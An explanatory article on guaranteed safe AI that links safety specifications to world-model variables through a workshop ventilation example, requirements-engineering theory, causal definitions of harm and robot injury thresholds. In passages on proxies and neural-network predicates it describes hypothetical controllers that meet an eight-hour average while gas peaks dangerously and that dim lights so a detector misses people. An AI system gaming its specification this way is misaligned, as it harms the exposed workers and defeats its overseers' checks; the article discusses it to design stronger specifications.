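# Connecting safety specifications to the variables of a formal world model

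## World models, safety specifications and verifiers

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers produce a quantitative guarantee about an AI system's behaviour, ideally a mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and described its three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the state of the world changes in response to the AI system's outputs. The *safety specification* is a formal statement, in the world model's variables, of which behaviours are acceptable. The *verifier* is a procedure that proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification within the world model.

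Safety proofs are attractive because testers can try only some of the situations a system will meet, and their results carry over only while conditions stay the same. A self-driving car's clean record over a million miles becomes weaker evidence of safety if other drivers begin to behave more aggressively around such cars. A proof covers every situation that the world model contains, but no others. A specification can therefore forbid a harm only if the model's variables can represent it.

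Specifications for physical safety need a world model, because whether an output injures somebody depends on what happens after the AI system produces it. A world model describes this mathematically. Some other useful properties can be specified using only the system's inputs and outputs, as Dalrymple (2024) grants in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme. One is adversarial robustness, which roughly means that small malicious changes to an input do not change the output.

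### A workshop with a carbon monoxide leak

Suppose that an AI system controls the ventilation of a workshop of 100 cubic metres, where carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas without colour or smell, can leak from a heater. The engineers' world model has three *state variables*, quantities whose values it tracks:

- *c*, the average concentration of carbon monoxide in the room, in parts per million (ppm);
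- *o*, which is true when the room is occupied and false when it is empty;
- *v*, the position of the vent, open or shut.

A *state* gives a value to each variable, such as *c* = 12, *o* = true, *v* = shut. The *ontology* of a model is the kinds of things, quantities and relations that it can represent. This model's ontology consists of one room, one gas, one vent, and the presence or absence of people. It does not include individual workers, fire or a second gas.

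A *predicate* is a condition on state variables that is true or false in each state. "*c* is at most 35" is a predicate. So is "if *o* then *c* is at most 35", which is false only in those states where somebody is in the room and the concentration exceeds 35; an empty room satisfies it at any concentration. Predicates describe single moments. For behaviour over time engineers use temporal logic, whose formulas apply to a whole *trajectory*, the sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on through which the model passes. The formula "always *P*" is true of a trajectory exactly when the predicate *P* is true in every state of it. The safety specification for the workshop is:

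always (if *o* then *c* ≤ 35)

A single moment at 36 ppm with one person present makes the formula false for the whole trajectory, however well the controller performs afterwards. Engineers can also require the formula to hold with a minimum probability, such as 0.999 over a year.

The number 35 simplifies a real exposure limit. In the *Carbon monoxide* entry of its chemical hazard guide, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommends a time-weighted average of at most 35 ppm, with a ceiling of 200 ppm. Unless an entry states otherwise, NIOSH takes such averages over a working day of up to ten hours. A shift with two hours at 60 ppm and eight hours at 25 ppm averages 32 ppm, so it would meet the recommended limit but violate the workshop's formula. The formula is stricter because if *c* never passes 35 while people are present, their average exposure cannot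 pass 35 either, and *c* stays well below the ceiling. The same entry lists the limit set by the American regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which is an average of 50 ppm. A choice like the one between 35 and 50 cannot be settled mathematically, so Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification to encode "societal risk criteria", which they would ideally leave to collective deliberation.

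### The formal definition

An appendix to the 2024 paper states the framework in sets and functions. Let *A* be the set of actions (here, opening or shutting the vent), *S* the set of states and *O* the set of observations (here, readings from a gas sensor). Write Δ(*X*) for the probability distributions over a set *X*, and 𝒫(*X*) for the subsets of *X*. Let Π be the set of all policies and *M* the set of all world models. Then:

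- A policy π : (*O* × *A*)* × *O* → Δ(*A*) is the AI system's decision rule. It takes the history of observations and actions and returns a distribution over the next action.
- A world model *m* : *S* × *A* → 𝒫(Δ(*O* × *S*)) takes a state and an action and returns a set of distributions over the next observation and state.
- A safety specification ψ : Π × *M* → [0, 1] gives a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model.
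- A verifier *V*_ψ : Π × *M* → 𝒫([0, 1]) computes or estimates that number, and may return a range instead of a single value.

A guaranteed safe AI system is a tuple ⟨π, *m*, ψ, *V*_ψ⟩ in which *V*_ψ(π, *m*) lies in a permissible set, such as the numbers from 0.999 to 1.

The world model returns a *set* of distributions because it has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. A single distribution expresses the probabilities the engineers have (Bayesian uncertainty). If they have no probabilities (Knightian uncertainty), the model lists the possibilities without weighting them, and the guarantee must hold for each one.

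To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the engineers assume that the leak never exceeds 1 litre a minute, that the open vent replaces 2,000 cubic metres of air an hour with clean air, that the gas mixes evenly and instantly, and that people may enter or leave at any time. If *L* is the leak and *Q* is the flow through the vent, both in cubic metres an hour, the concentration *c* changes at a rate of (10⁶*L* − *Qc*)/100 ppm an hour. At the largest leak, the concentration rises by 10 ppm a minute with the vent shut and settles at 30 ppm with it open.

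Suppose a controller measures *c* exactly, once a minute, and opens the vent for the next minute if the reading is 20 ppm or more; otherwise it shuts the vent. If the reading is below 20, the vent is shut and the concentration rises by at most 10 ppm, so it ends the minute below 30. If the reading is between 20 and 30, the vent is open and the concentration moves towards a level no higher than 30, so it cannot pass 30. A room that starts at 30 ppm or less therefore stays at 30 ppm or less, whoever is inside, and the specification holds on every trajectory that the model allows. If ψ is the lowest probability of "always (if *o* then *c* ≤ 35)" across those possibilities, the verifier can return exactly 1.

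Few proofs about AI systems will be this easy, and the framework allows weaker results. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, which gives a sound bound on the probability of failure with a proof that people can read and check. They argue that strong guarantees need Level 8 or higher. At Level 8, the verifier runs for a finite time, and a formula gives how much of the system's state space remains uncovered. At Level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, but the proof may be too long for a person to read.

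The tuple describes only a model of the workshop, and the real workshop can behave differently. Suppose the heater cracks and leaks 2 litres a minute. With the vent open, the room now settles at 60 ppm and the people in it breathe more than the specification permits. The proof is still valid, because it assumed leaks of up to 1 litre a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to lower the guarantee to allow for such errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for *n* steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts once a minute for a year, *n* is 525,600. An ε of one in a billion gives a guarantee of about 99.95 per cent, and an ε of one in a million gives about 59 per cent. The formula therefore needs an accurate estimate of ε, which has to come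 from outside the proof.

Engineers can also watch for the failure while the system runs. In the workshop, a rise of more than 10 ppm in a minute contradicts the assumption about the leak, and a monitor could then sound an alarm and hand control to a simple backup that keeps the vent open. Such a monitor helps only with errors that affect the sensor readings.

### How much detail, and how much trust

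A world model must be detailed enough to express the specification. Without *o*, the workshop model could not express "if *o* then *c* ≤ 35". The nearest substitute, "always *c* ≤ 35", would require the controller to keep *c* within the limit even when the room is empty. A world model need not be complete, and the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate.

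Dalrymple and colleagues add that more abstract states can make a specification easier to express and verify, but may reduce accuracy. Suppose the engineers replace the number *c* with a variable that has two values, "low" (at most 35) and "high". The specification shortens to "always, if *o* then low", and the model has only eight states, which a computer can check one by one. But a room at 34 ppm and a room at 2 ppm are now both "low". The room at 34 ppm could turn "high" after a minute with the vent shut, so the model has to allow that step for both. The controller that opens the vent at 20 ppm no longer passes, although it is as safe as before, and the engineers can verify only a cruder one that never shuts the vent.

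The framework also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, to overestimate them. The limit to relevant effects narrows this requirement considerably. If the specification is about carbon monoxide, for example, a model that leaves out solvent fumes still meets the requirement, even though the fumes may poison the same workers.

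Detail is separate from trustworthiness, for which Dalrymple and colleagues give a scale. It orders world models by how much safety each kind would provide if its builders succeeded:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design of the AI system.
- Level 1: a simulator that engineers have trained from data and whose workings nobody can inspect.
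- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models made by humans, such as those in the scientific literature.
- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps produced with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models of real-world phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws, meaning that they allow every behaviour that the laws allow, and possibly more.
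- Level 5: no world model again, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

The workshop cannot reach Level 5, because in some possible world the leak overwhelms any vent. The paper places hand-written models of known or controllable settings, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. That seems generous, since by the wording of the scale a ventilation equation that experts have checked belongs at Level 3 until somebody proves its relation to the underlying physics. Even then the physics would not supply the number 35, because, as the paper notes, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. One system may mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it.

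People are the hardest part to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check every one. The workshop model does this by letting people enter at any moment. If the engineers had assumed that nobody arrives before eight in the morning, a controller could save heat by letting the gas build up all night and clearing it at half past seven. The proof would still succeed, even though a cleaner who arrived at five would be exposed to the gas.

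A broader objection is that the world is too complex for any adequate model. The authors reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate world models are possible. But this would not show that people could use such a model to write specifications, because it might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that no one can read. People writing a specification need variables they can recognise as "occupied" or "at most 35 parts per million".

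### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is building tools for this kind of work in a £59 million programme, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. In the programme's 2024 thesis, Dalrymple proposed "gatekeepers", AI systems that would let an autonomous agent act only within verified limits, and hoped that working examples would produce a consensus in favour of deploying powerful AI in this way. Ammann, the new programme director, dropped that aim in version 2.0 of the thesis, from May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before and redirects the programme towards societal resilience, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has also moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, because it now expects frontier AI systems to acquire many of the needed skills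 by default. The programme ends in late 2027.

Both versions seek a "meta-ontology", a common framework in which specialists can express and combine many modelling languages, such as differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets. Dalrymple distinguishes this from an ontology, which lists the kinds of entities in the world and their possible relationships. He thinks humans cannot fix an ontology in advance. A meta-ontology would let a ventilation engineer connect the workshop model to a colleague's model of the heater, but they would still have to decide whether to include *o* and what should count as occupied. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit with particular care.

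## From a harm to a condition on model variables

The workshop's variable *o* is true when the room is occupied, but the engineers still have to decide whether a worker standing in the doorway makes the room occupied. *Grounding* is the stated link between a model variable and what it stands for in the world. Without it, nobody could check "if *o* then *c* ≤ 35" against the real workshop, because they wouldn't know which situations make *o* true.

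Software engineers studied this problem long before anyone proposed proofs about advanced AI systems. A standard treatment is *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. In Zave's own summary, the environment is "the only thing" that requirements are about. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary, takes two definitions from the paper:

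- A *designation* is an informal description of what a basic formal term refers to in the environment.
- A *definition* is a formal description of a term, using other terms that already have a designation or a definition.

"*o* is true when any part of a person's body is inside the four walls" is a designation. "*Exposed* means *o* and *c* > 35" is a definition, which only gives a short name to a condition on *o* and *c*. Only the designations connect a specification to the world, however many definitions it contains.

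Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, advises engineers to designate only a few terms and to choose terms whose instances people can recognise reliably. For family relationships, "male", "female" and "parent" are enough, since "uncle" and "niece" can be defined from them. Even a word in everyday use can be unsuitable. Airline staff regularly talk about "flights", but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. "Poisoned" is also unsuitable, because it is unclear whether a worker with a mild headache after an hour near the heater qualifies.

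### The entailment rule

Jackson also gives a rule for when a set of descriptions is complete. Let *R* be the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. Let *E* be the domain knowledge, which holds however the machine behaves, and let *S* describe what the machine does at its boundary with the environment. Then *R* must follow from *E* and *S*:

*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

Jackson calls *S* the specification, which can be confusing because the safety specification in guaranteed safe AI corresponds to *R*. The world model contains *E*, and *S* describes the controller.

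One of Jackson's examples is a lift that has to stop level with a floor. The machine can only switch the motor and read a sensor, which comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. According to the domain knowledge *E*, a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the machine switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops 0.25 inches below the floor. If the brakes wear and the car travels 12 inches instead, the machine still meets *S*, but *R* fails because *E* is no longer true.

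Under the rule, *R* must follow with no further knowledge of the environment, so *E* must include every fact the argument uses. In the workshop, the bound on the leak, the airflow through the vent and the controller's rule entail "always (if *o* then *c* ≤ 35)". They do not entail that nobody is poisoned unless *E* also asserts that people who breathe air at 35 ppm or less do not get poisoned. This is a medical assertion, which the verifier cannot test.

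Some requirements fail the rule no matter what the software does. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift request cancelled if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so no program can meet this requirement. A workshop requirement about each worker's exposure would fail too if the only detector reported whether the room was empty.

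### The quantity and its sensor reading

A variable called "carbon monoxide" might stand for the gas in the room or for the number that a sensor sends to the computer. Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, distinguish these using four kinds of variable. *Monitored* variables are quantities in the world that the system should measure, and *controlled* variables are those it should influence. *Input* and *output* variables are the contents of the computer's registers. In the workshop, the concentration *c* is monitored, the sensor value in the register is an input, the command to the vent motor is an output, and the vent's actual position is controlled. The concentration is also controlled, because the vent is meant to change it.

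Five relations connect the variables. NAT describes what nature and existing equipment allow, REQ what the system should permit, IN how the sensors behave, OUT how the actuators behave, and SOF what the software does. Write *m*, *i*, *u* and *k* for the histories over time of the monitored, input, output and controlled variables. The software is acceptable if, for all such histories:

NAT(*m*, *k*) and IN(*m*, *i*) and SOF(*i*, *u*) and OUT(*u*, *k*) together imply REQ(*m*, *k*)

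The proof about the workshop assumed a perfect sensor. Suppose instead that IN allows an error of up to 5 ppm either way. A reading just under 20 ppm can then mean a true concentration of almost 25 ppm. The controller keeps the vent shut for the next minute, and the gas rises by up to 10 ppm, so the concentration can end the minute just below 35 ppm. The specification still holds, but with no margin, and the proof fails if the error can reach 6 ppm.

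If the engineers had written the specification about the sensor's reading instead of the gas, placing the sensor in the fresh air beside the vent would make the specification easy to satisfy while the rest of the room filled with gas. Parnas and Madey recommend writing requirements in terms of the quantities users care about, even when the system must infer them from something else. A handbook prepared for the US Federal Aviation Administration relied extensively on their model, according to *From System Requirements to Software Requirements in the Four-Variable Model* (2013).

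Parnas and Madey point out a weakness in their acceptability formula. If IN is false, perhaps because the sensor has jammed at 5 ppm, the implication holds trivially and any software behaviour counts as acceptable. They suggest adding "fail-soft" versions, which assume less about the devices and require less of the system, and making the software satisfy all the versions.

### From a loss to a constraint

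Designations attach terms to the world but do not tell engineers which terms they need. Safety engineers usually begin with the harm and work towards the machine. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, the analysis starts with *losses*, outcomes that the people concerned want to avoid. It then identifies *hazards*, states of the system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. Each hazard gives rise to a *constraint* that the system has to satisfy. For the workshop:

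- Loss: carbon monoxide injures or kills a worker.
- Hazard: somebody is in the workshop while the concentration is above the exposure limit.
- Constraint: the concentration must stay within the limit whenever somebody is in the workshop.

The constraint translates directly into "always (if *o* then *c* ≤ 35)". The next step in the analysis is to identify how the controller could break it, for example by failing to open the vent, opening it too late or shutting it too soon.

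The constraint forbids the hazard instead of the loss because the loss also depends on factors outside the system's control, such as a worker's heart condition. The engineers assume the worst about these factors and keep the system out of states where they could lead to a loss. The method cannot guarantee that the list of losses is complete, so if nobody mentions fire at the first step, the final constraints will not cover it.

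### Four ways to define "poisoned"

The hazard above is measured by concentration, but the engineers could have chosen a measure more or less directly tied to what happens in the worker's body. The table compares four ways to define "poisoned".

| Predicate for "poisoned" | Variables it adds to *c*, *o* and *v* | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody is present and *c* is above 35 ppm now | None | Counts a worker who crosses the room in ten seconds |
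| A worker's eight-hour average is above 35 ppm | Each worker's presence and exposure so far | Misses short, severe exposures |
| Carboxyhaemoglobin in a worker's blood is above a chosen level | Each worker's blood level, breathing rate and level on arrival | Depends on quantities that no sensor in the room measures |
| A doctor has diagnosed carbon monoxide poisoning | Symptoms, visits to a doctor, test results, diagnoses | Misses undiagnosed cases, and comes too late to prevent any |

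The model must store past concentrations to compute the eight-hour average, because a worker's earlier exposure can't be calculated from the current concentration. With one reading a minute, a moving eight-hour window requires 480 stored values. The variable *o* is also no longer enough, because if two people take turns in the room, it stays true all day although each of them is exposed for only half the day.

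Carboxyhaemoglobin forms when carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Its level is much more closely tied to the injury than *c*, the concentration of the gas in the air. In a simplified model, a worker's carboxyhaemoglobin level *h* changes at the rate *a r c* − *b h*, where *r* is the breathing rate and *a* and *b* are constants for uptake and clearance. Somebody lifting crates therefore absorbs the gas faster than somebody at a desk. A smoker starts the day with a higher level, so a smoker can exceed the threshold in the same air where a non-smoker does not. Since the controller cannot measure *h*, a proof would have to cover every breathing rate and starting level that the engineers consider possible.

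A diagnosis of poisoning depends on whether the worker sees a doctor and whether the doctor orders the right test, so a model that includes diagnoses has to represent both people. Using diagnoses as the measure also allows false success, since they can fall while poisonings continue if workers stop reporting headaches.

Verifying the first of the four conditions takes the least domain knowledge, because the proof uses only the physics of the room. Justifying it takes the most, because all the medical reasoning is left to the assumption that 35 ppm is safe. Adding carboxyhaemoglobin as a variable puts part of that reasoning in the model, where experts can examine it, although choosing the threshold remains a medical judgement. Designers of robots that work beside people face a similar choice between limits on contact force and evidence of injury.

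### Harm as a comparison

All four predicates are specific to one gas. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a definition meant to apply to harm of any kind. It uses a *causal model*, a set of variables with equations that give each variable's value from the values of others. Some variables take their values from outside the model, and fixing those values fixes all the rest. To this the authors add an outcome variable, a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility *d*. An event harms somebody if two clauses hold:

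- H1: the utility of the actual outcome is below *d*.
- H2: there is an alternative to the event, and a better outcome, such that the event rather than the alternative caused the actual outcome rather than the better one.

A third clause defines *strict* harm:

- H3: the alternative would not in fact have led to an outcome worse than the actual one.

H2 uses "caused" in a technical sense. The test is to replace the event with the alternative, hold chosen other variables at their actual values, and check whether the better outcome follows. This test handles a case that simpler definitions get wrong. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. If harm meant only that he would have been better off without the heart attack, the heart attack would not count as a harm. In the causal model, Batman dies if either the heart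 attack or the cannonball kills him, and the cannonball can kill him only if he is still alive. The cannonball did not actually kill him, so the test allows that variable to be held at "no" while the heart attack is removed. He then survives, so H2 holds. If the default is being alive, H1 holds as well.

People disagree about the default. In one example, Batman considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. Beckers and colleagues suggest that in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is to receive one, so the waiter is harmed. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the same act is no harm. Similarly, a controller that leaves the workshop vent shut at 20 ppm may harm the workers slightly if the default is clean air, but not if the default is air that meets the exposure limit. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for setting defaults. They regard this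 flexibility as a strength because it makes clear where the parties disagree. For a safety specification, somebody has to settle the default before the verifier can start.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm using a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that, under this definition, a doctor who follows the guidelines harms nobody even if the patient has a rare allergic reaction, because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' definition of strict harm is essentially the one in *Counterfactual harm*, except that it takes the largest harm over all possible default actions and adds a cut-off.

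The list of available actions can also change whether a harm is strict. Beckers and colleagues describe an automated car that injures its driver, Bob, by steering into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle. If the car's only alternative was to do nothing, which would have injured Bob more severely, then the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have steered clear. If the model includes the action "alert Bob", and Bob steers clear when alerted, the harm is strict.

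To evaluate the definition, a model needs the possible actions, the outcomes and their utilities, a default, and enough intermediate variables to separate one cause of death from another. It also needs equations that support counterfactuals. The world model in guaranteed safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues formally define it, gives only the probabilities of what happens next after each action. Suppose a tenth of workers fall ill with the vent open, and a tenth with it shut. These may be the same workers, or the gas may affect one group when the vent is shut and the cold air another when it is open. The probabilities are identical in both cases, but only in the second would a worker who fell ill with the vent shut have stayed well with it open.

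Checking for harm is also computationally hard in general. Beckers and colleagues expect the relevant models to be small enough that this matters little. That is reasonable for a court examining one accident, but much less so for a world model of a city. Dalrymple and colleagues, whose co-authors include Halpern, call the definition an appealing starting point but say that implementing it in a complex world model is a challenge, "to put it mildly".

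### Proxies under pressure

When a harm is hard to define or measure, engineers use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. What a proof about the proxy is worth depends on its logical relation to the harm:

- A predicate is *sufficient* for safety if no harm can occur while it holds.
- It is *necessary* if it holds whenever no harm occurs.
- It is merely *correlated* with safety if the two usually go together but either can occur without the other.

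"The workshop contains no carbon monoxide" is sufficient for avoiding carbon monoxide poisoning there. "Nobody has died of carbon monoxide poisoning" is necessary, but a worker may be seriously ill even when it is true. "The heater is less than five years old" is only correlated with avoiding poisoning.

A proxy that correlates with the harm may be good enough for monitoring an ordinary workshop. The correlation becomes unreliable when an AI system searches for the best behaviour that satisfies the proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it governs is good at optimising or planning.

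An eight-hour average can stay within its limit while the peak reaches a dangerous level. Suppose the heater leaks steadily at a third of the maximum rate. With the vent open, the room settles at 10 ppm, and with it shut, the concentration rises by 200 ppm an hour. Under the controller that opens the vent at 20 ppm, both the average and the peak stay low, so the average appears to be a good guide to safety. Now suppose another controller is trained to save heat by keeping the vent shut during the coldest part of the morning, subject only to an eight-hour average of at most 35 ppm. It can start at 10 ppm, leave the vent shut for 80 minutes and then open it for the rest of the shift. The average is about 34 ppm, which meets the constraint, but the peak is about 277 ppm, well above the 200 ppm ceiling that NIOSH recommends. The objective of saving heat is enough to produce this result, even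 if the controller has no aim of causing harm.

One answer is to use conservative predicates, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. A system confined to states that satisfy such a predicate stays safe however hard it optimises. "Always (if *o* then *c* ≤ 35)" rules out the 80-minute trick. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, after which optimising the measure further gains nothing. This removes the incentive to maximise the proxy, but in the workshop the system's other goals still push it towards the limit of what is allowed.

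The conservative formula reduces usefulness, because it makes the controller open the vent on the coldest morning even for a rise that would harm nobody. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a much stricter requirement, that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world at all. This would exclude most of the work people want such systems to do.

The claim that a condition on model variables is sufficient to rule out a harm is itself domain knowledge, and a strong optimiser may find exceptions to it. The average gas concentration in a room can stay at 30 ppm while a pocket of gas beside the heater is far more dangerous, and a model with a single variable for the whole room cannot represent the difference. Engineers should therefore test the claim in the conditions that the optimised system will create, as well as in existing conditions.

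### Predicates computed by neural networks

Some concepts can't be captured by any hand-written condition. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about the borderline cases. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

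Their scale of specifications, ordered on the same principle as their scale of world models, includes a way to learn such concepts from data:

- Level 0: no safety specification.
- Level 1: human judges assess the system by their intuitions and preferences.
- Level 2: a specification in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets.
- Level 3: hand-written formal specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to express.
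- Level 4: a logical formula in which neural networks connect some human concepts to physical states.
- Level 5: a specification that AI systems assemble from parts, all of which people have audited.
- Level 6: hand-written formal specifications of comprehensive properties, which take substantial effort to express.
- Level 7: a complete encoding of everything that humans might want, in every context.

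The workshop's formula is at Level 3. A general ban on harm, written out by hand, would be at Level 6. For a Level 4 version, suppose that a network *N* looks at camera images and decides whether the workshop is occupied. The specification becomes "always (if *N* reports a person then *c* ≤ 35)". A verifier can prove this without establishing anything about people whom *N* fails to see. The original specification can fail only if the new formula fails or if somebody is present above 35 ppm while *N* reports an empty room. So:

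P(real violation) ≤ P(new formula fails) + P(*N* misses somebody while *c* > 35)

The proof can reduce the first term to zero, but the second has to be estimated from evidence about the network, and it depends on the controller. Suppose people are in the room for 2,000 hours a year and *N* misses them in one minute out of every thousand, or 120 minutes a year. The controller that opens the vent at 20 ppm never lets the room pass 30 ppm, so these mistakes do no harm. A controller that saves heat by letting gas build up whenever *N* reports an empty room could expose people for all 120 minutes. If the controller can also dim the lights, and *N* misses more people in the dark, it may learn to dim them. An error rate measured before the controller was trained would then be too low.

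Learning the whole specification from human judgements has further difficulties. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most sources of data, even in unlimited amounts, do not identify a unique reward function (a numerical score for behaviour). The learned function is also usually not interpretable, so people cannot inspect it to see how it treats the cases that the data left open.

A network does less damage in the sensing equipment than in the specification. Engineers can keep *o* in the formula with its original designation and describe the camera and *N* in the relation IN, including the rate at which they miss people. The specification then remains at Level 3, and every missed person counts as an error. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar approach for automated vehicles, where engineers can formalise safety for the whole car without formalising what it means to classify an image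 correctly. This approach works for occupancy because a person can walk into the room and check, but it doesn't work for harmful advice because there is no independent variable to count the network's mistakes against.

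## Injury thresholds as an example of a measured harm

Engineers and doctors have related bodily injury, which no sensor detects directly, to quantities that sensors do measure, such as force, pressure and acceleration. Some of the most detailed work concerns collaborative robots, industrial machines that share a workspace with people without a fence between them. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, that limits how hard such a robot may press or strike each part of the body.

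### Limits on contact

Power and force limiting, one of four ways to protect workers in ISO/TS 15066, lets a robot touch people as long as the contact stays within set limits. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske et al., 2022) explains that, under this method, an unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain, and no injury is acceptable, however slight.

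The limits depend on how the force develops over time. In *clamping*, the force builds up slowly and remains when the robot stops, as when an arm pins a hand to a table. In an *impact*, the force peaks and falls quickly. The limits also depend on the shape of the contact. For blunt surfaces, the limit is a force in newtons (one newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams). For semi-sharp surfaces, it is a pressure in newtons per square centimetre, because a small contact area concentrates the force. The specification does not allow sharp surfaces. According to *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019), it also does not allow a fast robot to strike the head, the neck, or any body part that cannot move away.

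Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, a report for the German accident insurers, show how the two kinds of limit are meant to fit together. If *A* is the contact area, *p* the pressure limit and *F*₀ the force limit, the largest permissible force is:

- *pA* when *A* is at most *A*₀
- *F*₀ when *A* is larger than *A*₀

Nobody knows the changeover area *A*₀, so engineers have to check both limits. To express the whole rule, a world model therefore needs variables for the body part, the shape and area of the contact, the force over time, and whether the body part is free to move.

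The limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from two different sources. The pressure limits for clamping come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. The force limits for blunt clamping and the limits for impacts come from a survey of older literature, and the standard's committee treated them as provisional. Behrens and Elkmann examined more than 800 sources and concluded that the literature could not supply thresholds for impacts. Few of the studies covered impacts on volunteers, and those that did were unclear about which level of harm their figures referred to. Studies on cadavers and animals mostly used lethal loads.

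Han and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, add that the impact limits are the clamping limits from the literature multiplied by two. They also describe the standard's force limits as relating to the onset of injury, whereas Behrens and colleagues describe them as relating to the onset of pain. Users of the standard can apply the limits without resolving this disagreement, but it is unclear whether the limits refer to pain or injury.

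In 2025 ISO included its requirements for collaborative applications in a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its main standard for robot applications. Researchers still use the older document, ISO/TS 15066. For example, *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the rule that a collision may not exceed a person's pain threshold.

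### Measuring the onset of pain

The Mainz study used an apparatus from IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers. IFA's *Pain threshold map* defines the pain threshold as the point where a rising sense of pressure first becomes painful. The experimenters fixed each volunteer in position and pushed a rounded plunger, 14 millimetres square, against one of 29 points on the body. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons a second until the volunteer pressed a button. The study took three measurements at each point on about 100 volunteers and produced roughly 9,000 usable thresholds. IFA's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) explains that risk assessments class contacts at this level as unpleasant events, not injuries.

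A Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg then tried to replace the provisional limits. Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers at 28 points on the body, leaving out the neck muscle because doctors feared injuring the nerves beside it. They used the same kind of clamping apparatus as the researchers in Mainz, and for impacts a pendulum that struck the volunteer at up to 1.25 metres a second. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles in anticipation. After each impact the experimenter released the pendulum from slightly higher, until the volunteer said "stop". The true threshold lies between the last two impacts, so the researchers took the midpoint.

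The table gives some of the limits that Behrens and Pliske derived from these tests, together with the clamping pressures from Mainz that ISO/TS 15066 uses. The last column comes from a control group of 11 people whom the Fraunhofer team tested in the same way as the Mainz volunteers.

| Body point | Blunt clamping (N) | Blunt impact (N) | Clamping pressure, Mainz (N/cm²) | Clamping pressure, Fraunhofer (N/cm²) |
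|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 70 | 80 | 110 | 60 |
| Breastbone | 90 | 110 | 120 | 70 |
| Abdominal muscle | 60 | 80 | 140 | 40 |
| Palm, weaker hand | 160 | 360 | 260 | 70 |
| Fingertip, weaker hand | 160 | 410 | 270 | 80 |
| Middle of shin | 150 | 270 | 220 | 210 |

People tolerate brief impacts better than clamping, but the difference varies across the body. For blunt contact, the ratio of the impact limit to the clamping limit runs from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at a finger joint. Doubling the clamping limit to set an impact limit would therefore be too lenient for the temple and stricter than necessary for the finger joint.

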